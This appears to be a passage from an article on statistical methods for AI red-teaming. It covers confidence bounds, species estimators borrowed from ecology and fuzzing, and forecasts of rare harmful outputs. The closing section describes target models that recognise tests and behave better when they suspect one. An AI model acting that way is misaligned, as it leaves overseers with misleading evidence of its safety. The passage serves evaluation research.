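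Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts at one goal and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That is about 5% when $p$ is 0.3%, and lower for any larger $p$. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most about 0.3%. After $n$ failures in a row, the limit is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

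This limit applies to one attacker, target, goal and judge, and bounds nothing else. A different attacker might succeed on its first attempt.

The limit also rises if the attempts are less informative than they look. If the 1,000 attempts are ten near-copies each of 100 prompts, and copies of a prompt always fail or succeed together, the tester effectively has 100 attempts and a limit of 3%. If the attacker instead made ten attempts at each of 100 goals, the 0.3% limit applies to the average success rate across those goals. For any single goal, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%. If the judge detects only half of all real successes, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

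Even a true rate below 0.3% may be too high for a widely used system, because a million similar attempts by outsiders could produce up to 3,000 successes.

### Weaknesses as species

An attacker that succeeds only some of the time leaves a more informative record. Ecologists have long used similar records to estimate how many species they have missed. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he might find on a second trip.

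*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same idea to fuzzing. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the program's behaviour on that input is its species. In a test of an AI system, each distinct weakness can be a species, and the failed attempts together form one more, very common species. The tester first has to decide which successful attacks exploit the same weakness, which raises the grouping difficulties described earlier.

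To estimate the discovery probability, the chance that the next attempt exposes a new weakness, let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt exposes weakness $i$. The weakness stays hidden through $n$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected discovery probability after $n$ attempts is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Nobody knows the values of $p_i$, but the tester can count the weaknesses that appeared exactly once. If $f_1$ is that number, its expected value is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

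$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

This is the expected discovery probability after $n-1$ attempts, which is almost the same as after $n$, so the tester can use $f_1/n$ as an estimate. A more intuitive argument leads to the same estimate. An attempt would have been a discovery if it had come last only when no other attempt exposed the same weakness, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ attempts.

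This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers.

Suppose attacker A makes 1,000 attempts and finds 12 distinct weaknesses. Five appear once, three appear twice and the rest appear more often. The estimated discovery probability is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so A should need roughly 200 more attempts to find its next new weakness. This estimate is rough because only five weaknesses appeared once. Its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the true value could easily be 1%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how many theorems language models know, calls the method's variance extremely high.

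### How many weaknesses remain

The discovery probability doesn't tell the company how many weaknesses are left. For that, Böhme uses an estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao. If $f_2$ is the number of weaknesses that appeared exactly twice, the estimated number unseen is

$$\hat f_0=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{999}{1000}\cdot\frac{25}{6}\approx 4.2$$

So A has probably missed at least about four weaknesses, which makes at least 16 in all. The estimate is a minimum because it is accurate only when the weaknesses are about equally easy to find. When some are much harder to find than others, the estimate is too low.

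The estimate is also very sensitive to chance. If one of the five weaknesses seen once had appeared a second time, both counts would be four and the estimate would fall to two. If one of the three seen twice had appeared only once, the estimate would rise to nine.

The same counts also give a forecast. The expected number of new weaknesses in $m$ more attempts is

$$\hat f_0\,(1-q^{m}),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+f_1/(n\hat f_0)}$$

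Here $q$ is the estimated chance that one attempt misses a given unseen weakness. For attacker A, the formula gives about three new weaknesses in the next 1,000 attempts. The discovery probability should then fall to about 0.15%. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample size.

Böhme tried these formulas on a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL against libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. Each combination of a path through the program and whether the program crashed counted as one species.

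| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

The estimates suggest that continuing was worthwhile after 12 hours but much less so after 24. AFL found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the discovery probability is also a cautious estimate of the chance that the next input causes a crash.

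The estimated totals were less steady. The figures in the table imply a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. So the 12-hour estimate was probably much too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

### Comparing what two attackers found

A second attacker offers another way to estimate what remains. Suppose A finds 12 weaknesses, B finds 10, and six of these are the same. B found half of A's weaknesses. If A's weaknesses are no easier or harder for B than any others, B presumably found half of all the weaknesses, so there are 20:

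$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of weaknesses that attackers A and B found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together they found 16, which leaves four unseen. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

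The estimate again depends on small counts. With five shared weaknesses instead of six, the attackers would have found 17 between them and the estimated total would be 24, leaving seven unseen. With seven shared, the estimate would leave about two unseen.

A bigger problem is that attackers tend to find the same things easy. Suppose a target has 40 weaknesses. Each attacker has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each attacker finds 12, and they share 8.4. The formula then gives

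$$\frac{12\times12}{8.4}\approx17$$

which is less than half the true number. The large overlap makes it look as if the attackers have found nearly everything, when they have mostly found the same easy weaknesses. Two attackers that run on the same language model or start from the same templates are especially likely to produce this error. Attackers that specialise in different areas have the opposite problem, because they share few weaknesses and the estimate comes out too high.

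Some weaknesses may be impossible for either attacker to find. If 20 weaknesses can be found, and A has a 60% chance of finding each one and B independently has a 50% chance, then on average A finds 12, B finds 10 and they have six in common, as above. Adding 30 weaknesses that neither attacker could find wouldn't change these numbers.

The company can apply the same formula to its original test of 100 goals. A achieved 62, B achieved 54 and both achieved 45, which gives an estimate of about 74 achievable goals. Between them, A and B achieved 71 different goals, so only about three of the remaining 29 would be achievable. The estimate is probably too low, because a goal that is hard for A is likely to be hard for B too.

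### Attackers that learn during the test

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every attempt has the same chance of exposing a given weakness. Most attackers break this assumption. An attacker may spend 900 attempts on emails, find nothing new for a long time, then discover that the target also follows instructions in calendar entries. It may then find one new weakness after another, even though the estimated probability of finding a new one had been close to zero.

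Coverage-guided fuzzers do something similar, because each input they save makes nearby code easier to reach. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the true risk in such runs. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. The paper introduces two new classes of estimators to correct for the bias.

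Adaptive bias also affects the rule for zero successes. The rule assumes that the chance of a crash stays constant, but AFL may have just saved an input from which a crash is easy to reach. For AFL's 63.6 million inputs without a crash, the rule gives an upper limit of about five crashes in 100 million inputs, far below the discovery probability of seven in a million. Böhme and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate the risk of an error directly in such a run, and that the discovery probability is a good upper bound.

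Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, correct for adaptive bias when forecasting how fast a fuzzer will reach new code. Their method has three steps:

1. Cut the run into many overlapping stretches, short enough that the fuzzer's behaviour changes little within each.
2. Shuffle the order of the results within each stretch, which removes any trend, and estimate the discovery rate from the shuffled data.
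3. Plot these estimates against time on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it into the future.

Longer stretches provide more data but also include more of the bias. On four of the five programs tested, the method's error was at least ten times smaller than that of the standard ecological forecast. It seems possible to use the method for an AI attacker, but a fuzzer produces millions of inputs, while an attacker may make only a few hundred attempts. An attacker that changes strategy suddenly would also be harder to forecast than a fuzzer whose progress slows gradually.

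Another proposal is to wait until as many program elements have appeared exactly once as exactly twice, when adaptive bias is claimed to become negligible. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this claim by running fuzzers with and without coverage feedback and checking whether the estimates agree at that point. They have not published results. In the invented case, A hasn't reached that point, because five weaknesses have appeared once and only three have appeared twice.

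Testers can already use a simpler check. Estimates of the total number of species often group inputs into blocks of time, such as 15 minutes. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that changing the blocks to five or 60 minutes shouldn't noticeably change the estimate. If it does, the estimate is probably unreliable. They plan to apply this check to 12 estimators on 32 real programs, and to test the same estimators on artificial programs where the right answer is known.

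### Clusters and false discoveries

Adaptive bias usually makes the estimated discovery probability too low, but other errors make it too high, such as when a single attempt exposes several new things. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a fuzzer's 100th input enters a rarely visited part of a program and covers about 1,000 new pieces of code. The number of pieces covered exactly once jumps from four to 1,021. Dividing that by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1.

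Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one piece of code seen nowhere else. Three inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the Good–Turing error. Testers who stopped at a set level of risk would have wasted about a seventh as much time with their method as with Good–Turing.

The same correction suits conversations with an AI agent, because one conversation can expose several weaknesses. If a single conversation exposed all five of attacker A's one-off weaknesses, the corrected discovery probability would be 0.1% instead of 0.5%.

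Grouping mistakes also inflate the estimate. Suppose A's 12 weaknesses account for 100 successful attempts, and the grouping software wrongly labels each of five attempts that exploited common weaknesses as a separate new weakness. Ten weaknesses now seem to have appeared once. The estimated discovery probability doubles to 1%, and Chao's estimate of the number unseen rises from four to about 17, because it depends on the square of $f_1$.

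More testing won't fix this. If the software mislabels 5% of successes and A succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the estimate will never fall below 0.5%, even after A has found everything. Responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes have the same effect if they resemble nothing else in the record. A tester who can check only a few successes by hand should therefore start with the weaknesses found only once. The opposite mistake is to merge a rare weakness with a common one, which removes the rare one from $f_1$ and makes the target look safer.

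### Why nobody can count the rarest weaknesses

Suppose the target also has 1,000 weaknesses that each appear in one attempt out of 100 million. The chance that any of them turns up in 1,000 attempts is 1%. A target with 16 weaknesses and a target with 1,016 would therefore almost always produce the same record, and no formula could reliably distinguish them from it. The extra weaknesses barely affect the discovery probability, but because of them the tester can't estimate the total without assuming something about how many very rare weaknesses exist.

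Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give a useful example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, although they draw a different lesson from it. They asked a language model the same question 15 times and sorted the answers into six meanings, three of which appeared once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. The true chance in their example is 21%, which they model as 21 unseen meanings with a 1% chance each. Chao's estimator gives 2.25 unseen meanings, about a tenth of the true number, even though the Good–Turing estimate is off by only one percentage point.

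They mainly want to show how unstable such estimates are in small samples. If one more meaning had been seen exactly once, the estimate would have been 27% instead of 20%, and with one fewer it would have been 13%. Their remedy moves the estimate towards 50% when the data look fragile, but in this example only to 20.4%.

Eriksson distinguishes between asking how much a searcher *could* discover and how much it *will* discover in a given number of further attempts. The second question is answerable without assumptions about rare species if the further attempts are no more numerous than the original ones. For much longer forecasts, Eriksson assumes a power law, under which the number of discoveries keeps growing as a fixed power of the number of attempts. If $S$ is the number of species found so far and $r$ is the number of further attempts as a multiple of $n$, the expected number of new species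 is

$$S\left[(1+r)^{f_1/S}-1\right]$$

The table compares this with the forecast based on Chao's estimator for attacker A's 12 weaknesses.

| Further attempts (invented) | New weaknesses, Chao-based forecast | New weaknesses, power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 9,000 | 4.2 | 19.3 |
| 99,000 | 4.2 | 69.8 |

The two forecasts are similar for the next 1,000 attempts but differ by a factor of about 17 for the next 99,000. Twelve weaknesses are far too few to show which assumption is better.

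Some weaknesses are out of this attacker's reach. An attacker that writes only English cannot expose a weakness that appears only in Zulu, so that weakness adds nothing to the attacker's discovery probability. Böhme says in a footnote that statistical claims about the fuzzer AFL hold only over the inputs AFL can generate. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme adds that such claims also cover only the flaws that the testing software can recognise. A memory-error detector won't flag an attack that gives a user extra privileges, however often the fuzzer triggers it. For AI systems, the equivalent limit is the judge's definition of misbehaviour.

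### When users do the sampling

The discovery probability is specific to whoever makes the attempts. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the same formula to ordinary users instead of a fuzzer. Suppose people testing an early version of a program send in 1,000 defect reports, and five defects are each reported only once. The formula again gives 0.5%, but this is now the estimated chance that the next defect a user encounters is one nobody has reported.

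A user-based estimate weights each defect by how many people encounter it. One defect on a sign-in screen can matter more than ten in an obscure menu, though a fuzzer might find the ten more easily. User-based and attacker-based estimates can differ just as much for an AI system. A jailbreak that an attacker finds in 1% of its attempts may require text that no ordinary user would type, while many users may encounter a harmful answer to a common medical question that no attacker tried.

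The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. They simulated a program with 20 bugs, each equally likely to affect a user. With 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the simulations. A conventional 95% upper bound would be too low at most 5% of the time.

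With 100 encounters, the estimate was high enough in 89% of simulations, but in about 89% of them all 20 bugs had already appeared. When a bug remained undiscovered, the true value was at least 5%, and the estimate could reach that only if five bugs had each appeared exactly once. The estimate was therefore too low in nearly every simulation where any bug was left to find.

The method also needs data on how many users encountered each defect. A bug list with one entry per defect would make every defect look as if it had appeared only once. The estimate describes only the version that users tested. If a sign-in bug stopped some of them from going further, fixing it lets them reach parts of the program they had never tried.

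### Forecasting when a known behaviour will appear

A developer may fear a specific behaviour that it has never seen in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting whether such a behaviour will appear after release, when a model answers far more queries than anyone could test. The method forecasts how dangerous the worst of many new queries will be, whereas the Beta-Binomial method described earlier forecasts success on a fixed set of goals.

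They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the behaviour. A query that fails in every test may still have a small elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, it follows

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

when $n$ is large. The researchers fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve.

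For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01%. Then $-\log_{10} Q$ falls from 6 to 4, a drop of one-third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, one query in 10,000 should reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Small probabilities add up over many queries, as they do over repeated attempts at one goal. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.001% chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

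Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models that are now outdated. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling many responses.

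| Forecasting the worst query | Their method | Simpler log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method therefore often works well but can fail badly, and it doesn't identify which forecasts will fail. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

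In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled many responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above 0.5.

They also used the forecasts to choose between two attackers, a cheap model and an expensive one. The cheap model could write 10 to 100 times as many queries for the same money, and the goal was to pick the attacker that would produce the most dangerous query. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A tester could use them to decide which attacker to run at length, but not when the two perform about equally well.

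These forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also concern one behaviour that the developer has already named, so they can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for.

Other methods measure rare probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model towards harmful responses so that they appear more often, then corrects for the steering. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into stages. It uses a safety model's internal activity to score how close each conversation is to a jailbreak, keeps the closest tenth, generates more conversations like those and repeats. Multiplying the shares from all the stages gives the final probability.

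This method takes roughly 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of one in 100,000, whereas direct sampling takes ten million for an error of about 10%. The estimates for one style of jailbreak were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although those values were uncertain by about 28%. Because the scoring requires examples of successful jailbreaks, this method is also limited to known kinds of jailbreak.

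### Species estimates in tests of AI systems

Few researchers have used species estimators in red teaming. Most uses with language models are in neighbouring fields. For instance, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have, to measure how uncertain the model is.

The closest match, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (November 2026), gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session with an AI system shows a kind of failure not seen before. The bound is "anytime-valid", meaning testers can check it after every session and stop whenever it is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't allow this, because a tester who keeps checking gets many chances to stop at a misleadingly low value.

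The bound held in experiments that grouped failures with a language model's categories or with embeddings. It also held when one session could contain several kinds of failure. But the experiments used the same grouping rule to compute the bound and to define the true probability of an unseen failure. They therefore confirm that the statistics work for a given rule, but they don't show whether the rule separates the flaws a developer would have to fix one by one.

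### Low discovery probabilities from weak attackers

A low discovery probability may mean that the target has few weaknesses left to find, or that the attacker has stopped producing new kinds of attacks. These three invented attackers each make 1,000 attempts on the same target.

| Invented attacker | Weaknesses found | Seen once | Discovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one template | 1 | 0 | 0% |
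| Attacker A | 12 | 5 | 0.5% |
| A more inventive attacker | 40 | 20 | 2% |

The attacker that repeats one template has the lowest discovery probability because it is the worst at finding new weaknesses. Its estimate is accurate, since another 1,000 attempts with the same template would probably reveal nothing new, but a company that took 0% as a sign of safety would be badly wrong. Training can push an attacker toward this kind of repetition, as in Tava's experiment, where the attackers succeeded more often while their attacks became more alike.

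The discovery probability is therefore better for deciding when to stop an attacker than for ranking attackers. For comparisons, Böhme suggests the number of species a fuzzer can reach and the number it discovers per input. The inventive attacker scores higher on both measures, although the first is only as accurate as the estimate of the total.

Running a different attacker is a simple check. In the capture-recapture example, A had missed four of the ten weaknesses that B found. If A's discovery probability was only 0.5% at the time, that low probability reflected the limits of A's search more than the safety of the target.

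### Targets that recognise tests

All these methods assume that the target behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. This may not hold if the model can recognise a test, as the agents that Abdelnabi and colleagues describe did during a web research test. If a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

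Suppose a target always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 attempts. If all 1,000 attempts fail, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use is then about 7%, rather than the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 attempts counted. The tester may not know which 40 attempts these were, or whether there were any.

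If a weakness appears only when the model treats a conversation as real use, a test that the model detects can't reveal it. The weakness never adds to the number seen once, so the Good–Turing and Chao estimates don't include it. Capture-recapture doesn't help either, because the model behaves cautiously with both attackers and they miss the same weaknesses. More attempts in the same setting would only shrink the estimates further. Reports from real users avoid part of this problem because they come from ordinary use, but they arrive only after people have encountered the weakness and include only what someone noticed.
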